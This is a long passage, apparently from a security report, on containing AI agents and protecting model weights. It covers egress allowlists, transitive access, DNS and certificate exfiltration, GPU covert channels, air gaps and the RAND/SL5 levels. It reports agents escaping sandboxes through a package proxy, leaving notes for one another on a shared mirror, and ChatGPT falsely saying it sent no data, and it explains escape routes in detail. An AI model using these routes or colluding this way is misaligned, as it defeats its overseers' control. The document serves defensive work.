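The same reasoning applies to more ordinary lists. Cloudflare's example of a restricted sandbox permits github.com, a code-hosting site, and npmjs.org, a package registry. Both accept uploads from anyone with an account, so an agent that receives an attacker's credentials might send data to either. A narrower rule would allow downloads from one repository and block every other request. For cloud storage, Tuttle recommends permitting a single storage area instead of the provider's whole network.

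To fix Cowork, Anthropic put a second proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to its API. Each session has its own token, and the proxy rejects any request that carries a different credential. Claude can still upload files, but not with a key that an attacker has planted. The proxy also blocks request headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from another address, since that would have been another way around the network controls.

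Putting this proxy inside the virtual machine was a compromise. Anthropic's servers cannot distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program, so they cannot check whether a request carries the right key. The right token is available inside the virtual machine, but a control there is more exposed if the agent becomes root. Vercel offers a way to identify the sender from outside the sandbox. Its firewall can forward a request to the customer's own proxy with a signed token that names the sandbox it came from.

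The repair also covers only one address, so an administrator who adds another domain to the list has to work out what that domain permits. Cloud Security Alliance's *Top 6 Claude Cowork Security Risks to Watch* warns that Cowork's web search and web fetch tools bypass the network egress controls. The product's documentation mentions this, but administrators can easily miss it.

### The prompt pasted by a deceived employee

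In the Cowork attack, the malicious instructions came from a file, so a filter could in principle notice that the user had not asked for an upload. In Anthropic's exercise of February 2026, Claude sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. A filter could not have made the same check there, because the employee had pasted in the instructions. They had arrived in what looked like an ordinary request for help, and most of the prompt read like routine set-up steps.

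Anthropic argues that a human contractor given the same script would have acted the same way. It concludes that only limits on the environment, such as blocked traffic or a file boundary, work in this situation.

"Only" may be slightly too strong. A developer could train a model to refuse to send credentials to unknown addresses no matter who asks, and that would probably lower the figure of 24. But training would not guarantee refusal. An attacker who can rewrite the prompt can keep trying until one version works, whereas the environmental limits don't depend on how the request is worded.

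Network controls must meet two conditions. First, the user must not be able to waive them, because an employee who had just pasted the prompt in good faith would probably also have approved a network request that seemed to be part of it. Second, the allowlist must not contain a service that accepts uploads to any account, because the attacker could then have sent the credentials through an approved domain, as in the Cowork case. Keeping the credentials file away from the agent avoids both problems, but it also prevents legitimate work that needs those credentials, unless a proxy outside the sandbox adds them.

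After the exercise, Anthropic staff posted the working prompt in an internal Slack channel to discuss it, and someone pointed out that some of the company's agents read Slack. The staff added a marker string to the thread so they would notice if an agent read the prompt.

### Transitive access

Transitive access means reaching a forbidden system through a permitted one. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) states that a workload that can take over an allowlisted destination can reach whatever that destination can reach. A takeover is unnecessary when the permitted service will fetch any address a caller names.

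The graph below makes this easier to check. An arrow from one system to another means the first can open a connection to the second and send it a request.

```
sandbox ---> package service ---> internet
```

The sandbox's allowlist has one entry, the package service, so the sandbox has no direct connection to the internet. But the package service connects to the internet, and the sandbox might reach the internet through it. The sandbox's own network rules don't show this indirect route. To find every system the sandbox might reach, one traces the allowed connections from the sandbox, then from each system found, until no new system appears.

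The full set is an upper bound, because a path may exist that an agent can't use. For example, the package service might accept only the names of known packages. An agent can use the second arrow if the service fetches arbitrary addresses, whether by design or because of a flaw, or if the agent gains control of the service. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents used flaws in such a package proxy to get out. JFrog, which makes the proxy, has since told its customers to assume that agents will find and use any resource they can access.

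GitLab recommends letting the package service contact only the registries it needs. The reachable set then contains only the package service and those registries, which is much smaller than the whole internet, but public registries accept uploads, so data may still be able to leave through them. GitLab also advises operators to block administrative functions that a sandbox never needs, watch for unusual traffic at the proxy, and protect any internal service open to untrusted code as if it faced the internet.

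A larger change is to replace the package service with a read-only store that somebody fills from outside:

```
sandbox ---> read-only store <--- importer ---> internet
```

The importer is a separate system that downloads packages, checks them and copies them into the store. It has internet access, but the sandbox cannot reach it because the store has no outgoing connections. The sandbox can now reach only the read-only store, directly or indirectly. An agent that takes complete control of the store gains the packages on it but no new connection. The guarantee now depends on the network having no outgoing path from the store, which is simpler to check than the previous requirement that the live service have no serious flaws.

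Giving every sandbox read-only access also prevents agents from passing messages to one another through the store's files. OpenAI's agents could leave notes for one another on the company's package mirror because they could write to it.

A malicious package can still bring harmful code or instructions into the sandbox. The importer also receives replies from the store when it copies files, and a compromised store could use those replies to attack the importer. A data diode, a hardware link that carries data in only one direction, would remove that return path. If an agent can ask staff to import a missing package, the request also carries information out of the sandbox.

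The main drawback is delay, since an agent that needs a library nobody has imported must wait or do without it. A task that depends on current web pages may be impossible. This approach has precedents outside AI, such as Red Hat's instructions for installing Python packages from a private mirror in an environment disconnected from the internet.

OpenAI's sandboxes may not have needed a live service. Jason Keirstead of the security company LangGuard AI called their access to a caching proxy "entirely unnecessary", according to The Stack's *OpenAI predicted Hugging Face attack*. OpenAI's new rules forbid high-risk workloads from having direct or transitive internet access. Workflows that need internet access get only a cached service, which would break the rule if it fetched live pages for them.

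### Testing a claim of no internet access

A setting labelled "no internet access" may not block every path out of a sandbox, even if the operator intended it to. In 2026 researchers found open paths out of several commercial sandboxes that seemed closed.

One overlooked path out of the sandbox was the domain name system (DNS), which turns names such as example.com into numeric addresses. If the nearest DNS server does not have the address, it queries other servers until it reaches one run by the name's owner. A lookup can therefore carry a small amount of information to an outsider who owns a name, even when the sandbox cannot connect to them directly.

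Check Point Research showed that data could leak out of ChatGPT's code sandbox through domain name lookups, which still worked although the sandbox blocked ordinary internet connections. In a demonstration, a user uploaded laboratory results to a customised version of ChatGPT and asked it to interpret them. The patient's identity and the model's medical assessment reached the researchers' server without any warning to the user. When asked, ChatGPT said it had not sent the data anywhere. An attacker could also use the lookups to send commands into the sandbox. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem, and it finished deploying a fix on February 20, 2026.

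Amazon had a similar gap in AgentCore Code Interpreter, a service that runs agents' code. Researchers at BeyondTrust, a security company, found that it allowed name lookups even in a mode described as having no network access, according to The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026). Amazon decided this was intended behaviour and advised customers who need complete isolation to filter name lookups and use a different mode, which runs inside a private network. The possible damage depended on the sandbox's permissions. If a customer had given it broad rights to cloud storage, an attacker could read that storage and send its contents out.

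Vercel's sandbox had already dealt with this path, because its firewall also applies the allowlist to name lookups. In August 2026 Tuttle listed several ways network rules fail and wrote that a sandbox must account for every path untrusted code can use to communicate. That month Vercel also invited outsiders to attack the sandbox. The two-week programme had a million-dollar budget and covered the network firewall and the virtual machine, according to ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox*.

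In October the security start-up AIR reported another way out of the sandbox. A server that receives a digital certificate may contact another system to confirm that the certificate is valid. AIR found that a specially made certificate could cause an approved server to contact an attacker's server and pass information to it. This connection was an outgoing arrow missing from the graph. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) explained that the sandbox never communicated with the attacker directly.

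AIR said Vercel had asked for time because it did not yet know how to fix the problem. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR found no evidence that anyone had used the flaw in a real attack, but could not rule it out.

A researcher's write-up, *allowedDomains*, describes a fault in Anthropic's open-source sandbox software. According to the documentation, an empty list of allowed domains meant no network access, but the code treated it as no restriction. A user who chose the strictest setting therefore got unrestricted network access.

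A useful test therefore starts from the sandbox's behaviour instead of its settings. The tester runs code inside the sandbox that attempts each kind of traffic, and checks whether anything reaches outside servers that the tester controls. The code should try more than ordinary web requests, because SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* also lists name lookups, telemetry (the monitoring data that systems send to their operators) and metadata channels as possible paths. The tester should also try to make each permitted service contact a third system, since testing only the traffic from the sandbox would not have revealed the flaw that AIR found.

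Network controls that pass a test may not stay secure for long. OpenAI notes that several unrelated changes, each harmless alone, can together open a gap over a few days. It is building automated tools that use its models to search for such gaps and repeatedly check that the controls still work. These tests can prove that a path exists, but if they find none, the next model or a more patient tester still might. AIR's researchers said the certificate flaw appeared to have been in Vercel's sandbox for a long time.

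## Logical separation and physical separation

Logical separation uses software, configuration or cryptography to keep workloads apart on shared equipment, as when a hypervisor runs two companies' virtual machines on one server. A network rule is also a form of logical separation, and a bug or a careless edit can undo it. An operator who worries about this can separate a workload physically, by giving it its own equipment, wiring or site.

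Many systems fall between logical and physical separation. A company may rent every server in a cluster and still depend on the provider's login system, which thousands of other customers use. Guidance from the US standards institute NIST, as reproduced by Powerpipe, treats isolation as a matter of degree. Its examples include firewalls, virtualisation, encryption with separate keys and, as the strongest form, air gaps.

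### From a shared host to a disconnected site

An operator can judge how separate a workload is by listing what it still shares with other customers. The table lists what is shared in five common arrangements. Products differ, so each row describes a typical case.

| Arrangement | Hardware | Network | Control plane | Staff | Software updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared host | Shared server, sometimes a shared GPU | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
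| Dedicated host | Own server, shared storage | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| Dedicated cluster | Own servers, usually own switches | Shared beyond the cluster | Usually shared | Shared | Shared |
| Dedicated region | Own data centres | Own inside, with links to the outside | Partly own; logins may be shared | Often shared | Shared |
| Disconnected site | Own | No outside connection | Own | Own, or the provider's | Same supplier, delivered by hand or one-way link |

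On a shared host, the hypervisor separates customers' virtual machines logically. Their networks are usually separated logically too. Amazon Web Services (AWS) explains in *VPC and Accompanying Features* that a customer's private network exists as software settings on AWS's common network.

Cloud customers can avoid sharing a server with other customers. AWS's *Host and Instance Features* describes three ways to do this. A Dedicated Instance is a virtual machine on an unshared server. A Dedicated Host also lets the customer choose which virtual machines go on which server. AWS reports little or no security difference between the two, and recommends Dedicated Hosts to customers whose software licences require particular hardware. A bare-metal machine has no hypervisor, but it still uses AWS's common storage and networking services. Different customers use the same bare-metal machine at different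 times, so AWS uses a security chip to check the firmware, the low-level software built into the hardware, every time the machine starts.

These products separate one customer's account from another's. An AI company that wants protection from its own agents needs a different boundary. AWS allows a Dedicated Instance to share its server with other virtual machines from the same account, so a company that runs its sandboxes and its weight servers in one account could end up with both on the same machine. To prevent this, it would have to use separate accounts or choose which server each virtual machine runs on.

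A dedicated cluster is a group of servers reserved for one customer. Proposals to keep model weights in a small enclave of machines usually start with such a cluster. A region is a group of data centres that a provider runs as one unit. A dedicated region serves one customer or one community, such as government agencies. A disconnected site has no network connection to the provider's other systems.

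A disconnected site often runs the same hypervisor, drivers and management programs as the public cloud, so a flaw in that software exists in both places. Separation stops an attacker from using the flaw in one place to reach the other, but it doesn't remove the flaw.

### The cloud providers' argument

Cloud providers earn money by sharing equipment, so they have an interest in showing that sharing is safe. AWS (2020) argued that virtualisation, encryption and policies written in software can match the security of physical separation and often exceed it. AWS now marks the paper as a historical reference. The reasoning, mostly from the chapter AWS's *Drivers for Physical Separation Requirements*, has four premises:

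1. Customers ask for separate equipment mainly because they fear unauthorised access.
2. The most common routes to unauthorised access are remote attacks, human error and insiders, and separate equipment does not reduce these risks while the system remains on a network.
3. Logical controls can keep tenants apart on shared equipment at least as well as traditional physical separation does.
4. Small separate environments cost more, have less redundancy and receive new security features late.

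If all four hold, a customer who insists on separate equipment gains little and loses something.

DISA's *Cloud Service Provider SRG* (2025), the US Defense Department's security guide for cloud companies, gives lawful access as a further reason to separate customers' data, besides unauthorised access. If investigators seize a storage device because of one customer, they may take another customer's data with it. The guide accepts encryption and careful access controls as ways to reduce this risk on a public cloud.

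AWS's point about common attacks is right about a locked cage, which doesn't make an internet-facing server any harder to attack remotely. The point doesn't apply to a disconnected site, which remote attackers cannot reach directly. It also depends on the attacker starting outside. An agent that runs hostile code is already on the host, so what else is on that host matters a great deal.

Small environments often lag behind larger ones in features, which is a drawback. For containment, however, a missing feature can be an advantage, because every supporting service is another possible route for a model to escape.

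The case for logical separation depends mostly on the strength of logical controls. AWS's *Logical Separation Compared to Physical Separation* lists private networks, encryption, one permission system across all services, logs of every request to those services, and records of past configurations. It also lists dedicated servers, a form of physical separation, for customers who want them.

### Leaks through shared processors and GPUs

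A side channel leaks information through timing, power use or shared hardware state instead of an intended interface, without the victim's cooperation. In a covert channel, a program deliberately sends the information, for example through the changes in machine speed that Lampson described. The same shared hardware can often support both.

*Vulnerability Disclosure Report* (Hertogh, Raymakers et al., 2025) describes an attack on ordinary cloud processors in which a malicious customer could read other customers' data on the same cloud infrastructure. The attacker needed no prior knowledge of the victims because the attack could identify them and the programs they were running. Its name, L1TF Reloaded, refers to the underlying flaw in Intel chips, which had been public since 2018.

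The damage depended on the provider. AWS had restricted the leak to non-sensitive data on the host, according to CyberScoop, while Google paid a reward of more than $150,000, the highest in its cloud programme's history. Both companies patched the flaw. The researchers said they did not conclude that either company's security was lacking, which gives some support to AWS's claim that good logical controls work. They ran their tests on dedicated hosts to avoid harming real customers. Renting a dedicated host also protects a customer from this kind of attack, because no other customer's program runs on the processor.

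The same problem arises in GPUs, where fewer people have examined it. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature divides one GPU into partitions so that several tenants can use it at once, each with its own share of the hardware. *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reports two leaks between partitions on the GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a GPU to a conventional processor.

Both leaks come from a feature that makes the module faster. When a GPU program repeatedly reads data from the conventional processor's memory, the hardware counts the reads. After 256 reads, by default, it alerts the driver, the software that operates the GPU, and the driver moves the data into the GPU's own memory. All partitions share a limited number of counters. If one tenant uses many of them, another tenant's counter disappears before it reaches 256, and the driver does not move that tenant's data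 on time. The second tenant can detect this by timing its own reads. In the experiments, the counters ran out when a program accessed about 360 to 380 blocks of memory, whether or not the two programs were in separate partitions.

The second leak comes from the driver. The tenants' containers on this module share one driver, so its work for one tenant delays the moves that another is waiting for. Activity in a tenant's ordinary memory also caused delays, so a spy could learn something about a tenant that was not using the GPU at all.

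Two cooperating programs in different partitions used the counters to send each other about 8,500 bits per second, with an error rate of 1.5%. At that speed, sending a 256-bit encryption key would take a few hundredths of a second, but sending the 810 gigabytes of weights in a 405-billion-parameter model would take about 24 years. Without the victim's cooperation, the spy identified which language model was running with around 90% accuracy or better, and estimated the length of the text the model was processing to within about five tokens on average, but did not read the text itself.

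NVIDIA told Nazaraliyev and colleagues that it did not consider the leak a security issue. It called the leak coarse and said that untrusted tenants do not share NVLink, its high-speed connection between processors. The researchers replied that their attack does not require tenants to share NVLink. Calling the leak coarse is fair if the aim is to protect weights, but it's less reassuring for an operator who wants to stop two agents from coordinating, because 8,500 bits per second is enough to send several pages of text a minute.

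Giving each tenant a separate GPU does not necessarily close every channel either. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) rented virtual machines on Google Cloud that had their own GPUs, but the GPUs were still connected by NVLink. Although the victim's machine did not communicate with the spy's, the spy could read counters that recorded traffic on the link after installing an older driver in its own virtual machine. From those counters it identified which 3D character the victim was rendering, with a score above 88% on a measure that combines missed and false identifications. The study used V100s, an older GPU model, and left later generations of NVLink for future work. Its setup is still an example of tenants sharing NVLink, which NVIDIA says untrusted tenants don't do.

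Shared memory hardware can let an attacker change data, not just learn it through side channels. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes an attack based on Rowhammer, in which rapidly accessing some memory cells disturbs neighbouring ones. The attacker alters the tables that control which parts of a GPU's memory each program may use, and can then read and write any of it. The attack also gained higher privileges on the host's main processor, despite a hardware barrier meant to restrict what the GPU can access on the host. It works on GPUs with GDDR6 memory, whereas the GH200 uses a different type.

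Hardware memory encryption can hide the contents of a program's memory from other tenants, but not necessarily the timing of the program's activity. Partly for this reason, Guillotine, a proposed hypervisor, gives a hostile model its own processor cores.

### Faults in shared software

Software that every tenant depends on can fail for all of them at once. One example is CVE-2025-23266, a container escape in NVIDIA's software that became public in July 2025. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* cites a similar flaw in the same software from 2024, and earlier escapes that gave access to customer data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, two companies that host AI workloads. Wiz, which sells cloud security products, recommends at least one strong barrier, such as virtualisation, between tenants.

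A virtual machine would not have helped against a fault that a security researcher found the same month in Entra ID, Microsoft's identity service. Entra ID checks who is logging in to an organisation's Microsoft services and what they may do. *One Token to rule them all*, the researcher's account, describes how two weaknesses together would have let somebody with a token from their own test account act as an administrator for almost any other customer. Microsoft's internal services used a special kind of token to act on behalf of users, and an old interface failed to check which customer a token came from.

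That would have given the intruder control of everything the customer ran in Azure, Microsoft's cloud, whether the customer's servers were shared or dedicated. Neither requesting the tokens nor reading data through the old interface left a record, so the logging that AWS counts among the strengths of logical separation would have been of little use. Microsoft said its internal records showed no abuse. The researcher reported the fault on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had deployed a worldwide fix by July 17.

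The speed of that repair supports the providers' case. One company's fix to a single service protected every customer without their having to do anything. If thousands of organisations had each run their own copy of the software, some would probably have stayed vulnerable for months. But an attacker who had found the fault first could have reached every customer through that service. A customer therefore has to weigh the frequent, small risks of separate copies against a rare failure in a shared service that affects everyone using it.

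Logical separation can also weaken through configuration drift, without any single fault. Each new project needs a firewall exception, a shared folder or an extra permission, and staff rarely remove all of them afterwards. For example, OpenAI observed that several harmless changes can together open a gap within days. AWS addresses drift by recording configurations automatically, so that staff can compare today's settings with earlier ones. This helps when somebody knows what the settings should be. Physically separate systems also drift, for example when a technician plugs in a cable for a repair and leaves it there. Software cannot easily keep a record of cables.

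### Air gaps and data diodes

An air-gapped system has no network connection to less trusted systems. An air gap would have closed the route that OpenAI's agents took through the package service in July 2026.

An isolated system still needs things from outside, most regularly software updates. When NVIDIA published its fix for CVE-2025-23266 on July 15, 2025, operators with an internet connection could install it at once. At a disconnected site, staff have to download the fix elsewhere, check it, carry it in and install it. Until they finish, the site has a publicly known flaw that a capable agent inside may find without reading about it.

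An update is also new code from an outside supplier. Wiz noted that attackers could exploit this flaw whether or not the host was exposed to the internet, because the malicious code comes inside the container that the operator loads. An attacker who had tampered with the operator's store of containers could have reached a disconnected host the same way. Removable media carry similar risks. Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, damaged equipment at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant with no internet connection, and investigators believe it arrived on a USB drive.

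People cross the air gap every day, and they can carry out secrets deliberately or move something harmful without knowing it. For example, if an isolated model writes a useful program and an engineer copies it to an ordinary computer, the program runs with whatever network access that computer has. The operator therefore has to check what the engineer takes out.

A data diode can replace some of this carrying. One common design is an optical cable with only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. Nothing can travel back, so the sender gets no confirmation that a file arrived. Ordinary internet protocols wait for that confirmation, so each end needs a special relay, and the sender usually repeats the data or adds extra information that lets the receiver repair errors.

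A data diode protects against different dangers depending on which way it points. If it points inwards, the site can receive updates and copies of web pages, and weights and secrets cannot leave through it, but a malicious update can still enter. If it points outwards, the site can send logs to a monitoring team and nobody can use the link to send in commands, but an agent that can write to the logs can also put other information in them.

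Jason Keirstead of LangGuard AI told The Stack that operators of high-security tests routinely put sandboxes behind a diode, and asked why OpenAI had not made outgoing traffic impossible. A diode works well for a test because evaluators can load everything beforehand and collect the results at the end. A single diode is a poor fit for a chat service, where users have to send questions and get answers. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions would allow this. Together they form a two-way connection again, but each direction has its own checkpoint where the operator can inspect what passes.

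### What the US Defense Department requires

The Defense Department sorts cloud services into impact levels by the sensitivity of the information they hold. The January 2025 version of its guide uses four levels.

| Impact level | Information | Separation from other customers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or low-sensitivity | Whatever a standard federal cloud authorisation requires |
| 4 | Controlled but unclassified | Strong logical separation, with monitoring for breaches |
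| 5 | More sensitive unclassified, including national security systems | Physical separation from non-federal customers |
| 6 | Classified up to Secret | Physical separation, in a closed environment at an approved site |

At the US Department of Defense's Impact Levels 5 and 6, logical separation is enough between federal tenants. The department thus trusts hypervisors and access rules to separate two military projects from each other, but not from the public. This makes sense if the department expects attackers to come from outside the government, but it offers less protection against a model that one of the projects runs itself.

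The guide defines infrastructure as servers, storage, the network between them and the provider's systems for managing them. This definition includes the building only from Level 6, so a Level 5 cloud can share a data centre with commercial customers. At Level 6, the site must have approval for classified information, and the closed environment must include processing, storage and management. The provider's facilities and staff also need security clearances.

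The guide's wording for Level 5 is not entirely consistent. One passage requires physical separation from non-federal tenants, while another allows logical separation from other unclassified clouds at Levels 2, 4 and 5. DISA, which wrote the guide, says it is reviewing the Level 5 rules with the National Security Agency.

AWS said in an undated blog post that it could meet the department's requirement for physical separation with virtualisation, encryption and dedicated hardware. An earlier version of the guide described a way to run Level 5 work on separate computing and storage equipment inside a Level 4 cloud. By June 2024 the guide no longer listed that method as acceptable, according to InfusionPoints (2024), a consultancy. If so, a dedicated host inside a more widely shared cloud no longer met the requirement for Level 5 work.

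The guide also tells military customers to encrypt stored data with keys that only they control. This logical method lets them make the data unreadable by destroying the keys, without help from the provider and without finding every disk that held a copy. Separate hardware offers no comparably easy way to destroy data. However, a model cannot run while its weights are encrypted in this way, so the method protects weights better in storage than in use.

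### Frontier models on classified networks

Cloud companies build separate regions for classified work. AWS, for example, operates Secret and Top Secret regions apart from its public cloud, and Google sells an air-gapped version of its cloud that customers can install on their own sites.

Before 2026, Anthropic's Claude was one of the only language models approved for the Defense Department's classified networks. It gained access through a 2024 agreement with AWS and the software company Palantir, which supplied the secure infrastructure, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic then fell out with the department over limits on surveillance of US citizens and on fully autonomous weapons. In late February 2026, OpenAI agreed to put its models on the classified network (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, 2026).

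On May 1 the department, which also calls itself the War Department, announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, AWS and Oracle, and left Anthropic out (DefenseScoop, 2026). The department said the eight companies would help deploy AI at Impact Levels 6 and 7. The agreements do not prove that each company's newest model was running at those levels. The department's published cloud guides do not define Level 7. Its companion guide for military customers says that missions above Secret follow other policies (DoD, 2025).

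Under Secretary Emil Michael told reporters that about 90% of the Defense Department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models by September. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him as saying that users of Maven, a Palantir system, were working with newer versions of ChatGPT and with xAI's Grok. Michael said they preferred these models to Anthropic's, but he was not a neutral judge because the department was fighting the company in court.

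Most military staff access these models through an unclassified service called GenAI.mil. Its versions of ChatGPT and Grok are approved for Level 5, according to ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil*. One official complained to Vincent that the service could not connect to other programs or an email inbox, and that users could not build agents. The official claimed that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude account. This fits AWS's warning that separate environments lag behind. The times are only one person's estimate, though, and the department says its staff have deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil.

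Some of those missing features would also weaken containment by opening routes to or from the model. For example, a model that cannot read an inbox cannot receive instructions from a stranger's email. As the department adds agents and connections, it will lose part of that protection even if the hardware does not move. A closed environment also contains other computers and many users, so an agent on a Secret network may be able to damage the systems around it even if it cannot reach the public internet.

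### Remote administration and shared logins

A provider might advertise an "air-gapped" region where customers' programs have no internet access, but which the provider's engineers manage from their usual offices over an encrypted connection. By the definition used here, the region has no air gap, because a network connection joins it to a less trusted system. Encryption stops outsiders from reading the traffic, but it does not stop an intruder who has taken over an engineer's laptop, or prevent an agent in the region from hiding instructions in an error message that an engineer's AI assistant will read.

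The answer changes if the engineers work at a second site that is just as secure and cut off. The two sites then form one isolated system, however far apart they are, and the air gap surrounds both. A buyer needs to know which other systems the administrators' computers can reach. The Defense Department's Level 6 rule deals with this by putting the management systems inside the closed environment. If the provider wants to monitor the region from outside, it can send logs out through a data diode and have cleared staff on site make any changes. Repairs will then take longer, especially at night or when the right expert lives elsewhere.

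A dedicated cluster that uses the provider's common identity service is harder to classify, because its hardware is physically separate but control over it is only logically separate. No other customer's program runs on its servers, so other customers can't exploit the processor and GPU leaks described above. But the identity service decides who may log in, start machines and change network rules. A fault like the one in Entra ID would let an intruder with a forged login enter the cluster as its administrator, and the dedicated hardware would give no more protection against this than a shared host.

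A separate identity service would fix this, but staff would need a second account, and a manager would have to remember to close both when somebody leaves the company. An easier step is to give the cluster its own signing keys, the secret codes an identity service uses to mark its tokens as genuine. The Entra ID researcher thought that Microsoft's national clouds, which serve governments and have their own keys, were probably safe from an attack launched in the public cloud, though he could not test this. He also thought it likely that one customer of a national cloud could have attacked another in the same cloud, because the faulty software was probably there too.

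## Security levels for model weights and limits on outbound data

Separate servers, logins and buildings cost money and slow people down, so a company has to decide how strong an attacker it wants to keep away from its weights. In 2024 RAND, an American research institute, published a scale for this decision in *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. The study examines how different attackers might steal a model. It covers 38 distinct methods of attack, according to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study. The RAND study estimates which attackers could carry out each method and defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5.

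### RAND's five levels

The table's list of attackers is based on a summary in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025). The last column gives examples of suitable controls against each attacker, not RAND's own list.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples of suitable controls |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Prompt software updates, a second factor at login |
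| SL2 | Professionals who look for easy targets and make a moderate effort | Encrypted storage, company-wide monitoring |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Few copies of the weights, two people to approve access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions, such as state agencies | Tight limits on outgoing data, checks on the model's answers |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions | No outside network, hardened buildings, intensive vetting of staff |

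Nevo and colleagues urged companies to start by keeping all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems, giving fewer people access to the weights, and hardening the interfaces through which other programs use the model.

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 by what a system can probably stop. Its wording for SL5 is weaker, requiring only a plausible claim that the system would stop most operations by attackers at that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of anything public, able to spend years and up to a billion dollars on one operation.

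Each level is defined by the attacker a company must be able to stop, so a company can't reach it just by buying a list of products. It is also hard to prove that a company has reached the highest levels. Hired testers can imitate a criminal gang, but nobody can hire a thousand of the world's best hackers to attack a system for several years. A claim of SL5 would therefore have to rest mostly on reasoning about the design.

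### Where developers place themselves

Anthropic grades its safeguards on its own scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), whose numbers do not match RAND's exactly. ASL-2 security covers opportunistic attempts to steal weights. Anthropic moved to ASL-3 with the release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, as a precaution, because it had not yet determined whether the model needed the stricter standard.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the attackers covered by the ASL-3 security standard include criminal hackers, terrorist groups, corporate spies and state programmes that use broad, untargeted methods. The standard excludes state programmes that specifically target Anthropic and "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as people who have lasting access to the systems that process weights or can request temporary access. ASL-3 therefore resembles SL3 in the outside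 attackers it covers, but it doesn't cover the employees best placed to steal a model.

Some of the controls still make theft harder for those employees. Anyone who wants access to the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval. The permission expires automatically. Company computers run only approved programs, and changes to sensitive code may need extra reviewers. Anthropic counts more than 100 security controls, most of which are also common at other security-conscious companies. At the time, 5.2% of its staff worked on security or closely related tasks.

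Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind these levels. The old version committed the company to pause development if it could not implement the required protections, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic now argues that some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, and GovAI gives a RAND security level as an example of such a commitment. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 moves its notes on ASLs to an appendix. The main text focuses on recommendations for the industry, a safety roadmap and regular risk reports.

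In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi writes that the ASL-3 protections should continue across Anthropic's models. He adds that the company recommends SL4, with defences against insiders up to and including the chief executive. The recommendation is what Anthropic thinks other companies should aim for, not a claim that Anthropic has reached SL4 itself.

The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also used RAND's scale, recommending higher levels for more dangerous capabilities. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, asks companies to state which attackers their security should stop, including insiders and outsiders without state backing. It does not name a RAND level.

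### The proposed SL5 network

SL5 is still a plan. Nevo, in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, called for a national effort to reach it, partly because AI models will make poorly funded attackers more capable. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in March 2025, wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Thiergart and colleagues wrote its draft standard, which concentrates on work that companies must start years ahead, such as buildings and specialised chips. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but don't necessarily endorse all of it. The task force also plans to build a prototype data centre with AI companies, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*.

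The design has a secure network with no internet connection, which contains smaller areas called weight enclaves. Only systems that need direct access to the weights belong in an enclave, such as those that train the model, run it or study its internal workings.

```
weight enclave  ---- limited output ---------->  wider secure network
                <--- prompts and signed code ---  (no internet link)
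```

Computers inside the enclave run only programs that staff have tested and cryptographically signed. The draft also bans interactive coding there, in which a researcher types a few lines, looks at the result and tries again. This heavily restricts people who study a model's internals, since even a small script would have to go through testing. But any program that runs beside the weights might read them, and code that does so is easy to hide in a hastily written script.

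Thiergart and colleagues point out that, even with signing, an attacker could leak data by combining several permitted operations that are each harmless alone. Current AI chips do not prevent this.

The draft predicts that the protected models will do much of their owner's research and so write large amounts of unreviewed code. Suppose a model proposes a new training method and writes a program to test it. The program leaves the enclave as text and runs in the wider network, on a separate physical or virtual machine with few privileges. The results then go back to the model as a new prompt. If the program is hostile, it has no direct access to the weights, but it is still inside a secure network full of research valuable to spies.

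Each enclave must occupy a single site. A company can have several enclaves but may not connect them directly by network, and anything too large for the limited link must travel on encrypted disks. This could make it impractical to train one model across several data centres, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data throughout training. Thiergart and colleagues give a speculative example of training in which the sites exchange updates by disk once a day. They ask for evidence on whether long-distance connections could be made safe enough to relax the rule.

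The wider network can cover several sites, including remote offices. Every link between them needs at least two encryption devices in a row from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic. All of this equipment must sit in rooms built to rules for handling government secrets. These rooms must be shielded against stray radio signals, contain no wireless devices, and have at least two authorised people present.

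Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves air-gapped, although each has a network link for prompts and answers.

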